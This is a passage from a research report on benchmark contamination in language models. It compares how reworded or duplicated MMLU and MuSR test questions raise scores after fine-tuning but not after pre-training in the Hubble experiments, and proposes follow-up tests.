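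Part of Olmo 3's gain from duplicates comes from a decline in the model it was compared with, which was trained without them. That model's accuracy on unseen questions fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. Measured against 57.4%, the gain is 5 points. The two Qwen comparisons don't have this problem.

The "natural" duplication rate comes from MBPP, whose elementary programming tasks are unusually common online. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because the experiment duplicated 125 questions at once, one training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. The result shows what would happen if a reasoning benchmark were as widely duplicated as MBPP, so it is not evidence that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

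### Why reworded MMLU questions had no effect in pre-training

In the Hubble experiment described earlier, Wei and colleagues put reworded MMLU questions into the pre-training data, but the models scored no better than guessing on the originals. Yang and colleagues had raised a model's MMLU score by 31 points with reworded questions. Wei and colleagues reused Yang and colleagues' rewriting instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference.

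| Study | Training stage | Exposures to each question | Share of the training data | Effect on the original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (MMLU) | Fine-tuning | 16 | All of it | +31 points |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1 or 5 | 2% or 10% | +10 or +13 points |
| Spiesberger and colleagues (MuSR) | Fine-tuning | 40, in four versions | 5% | +13 to +17 points |
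| Wei and colleagues (MMLU) | Pre-training | Up to 256, all different | Under 0.1% | None |

The definition of a duplicate affects how many duplicates a search finds, but it can't explain the conflict over MMLU. Yang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both used close rewordings of the test questions, but only the fine-tuned models improved.

The number of exposures can't be the whole explanation either, since the most frequent questions in Hubble appeared far more often than those in any of the fine-tuning studies. Concentration may still be part of it, as all the inserted texts together made up only 0.08% of Hubble's training tokens. In related runs with exact copies, Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had a weaker effect in 500 billion training tokens than in 100 billion. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the models had forgotten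 them by the end.

Hubble's questions came with only the correct answer, while the MuSR examples included full reasoning. Good worked solutions probably help a model with unseen questions, as the comparison of teachers suggests, but they don't seem necessary to raise its scores on questions it has seen. Yang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, from MMLU, and describe no added reasoning.

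Fine-tuning differs from pre-training in several ways. It comes last, so no later training can overwrite what the model learned. It often trains the model only on the answer, whereas in pre-training the answer is one token among many. It also starts with a model that can already do the task to some extent. Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% on MMLU before training on the reworded questions. The Hubble models could hardly do the test, so, as noted earlier, they may have retained answers they couldn't produce.

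These experiments can't separate the effects of training stage, concentration and initial ability, because all three changed together. Hubble's results on untouched questions are ambiguous in the same way. Even training on exact copies of test questions brought little or no improvement on the rest of each benchmark, and Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples in pre-training is too few to teach a task.

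A larger training run could remove the problem of low ability. The standard 8-billion-parameter Hubble model scored 53.9% on MMLU after 500 billion tokens, so an effect from reworded questions could be visible at that scale, although they would need five times as many copies to make up the same share of the training data. Another test, which would take less compute, is to briefly fine-tune the existing contaminated model on unrelated multiple-choice questions to teach it the format. If it then did better on the MMLU questions it had seen in reworded form than on those it had never seen, its earlier score would have understated what it retained.
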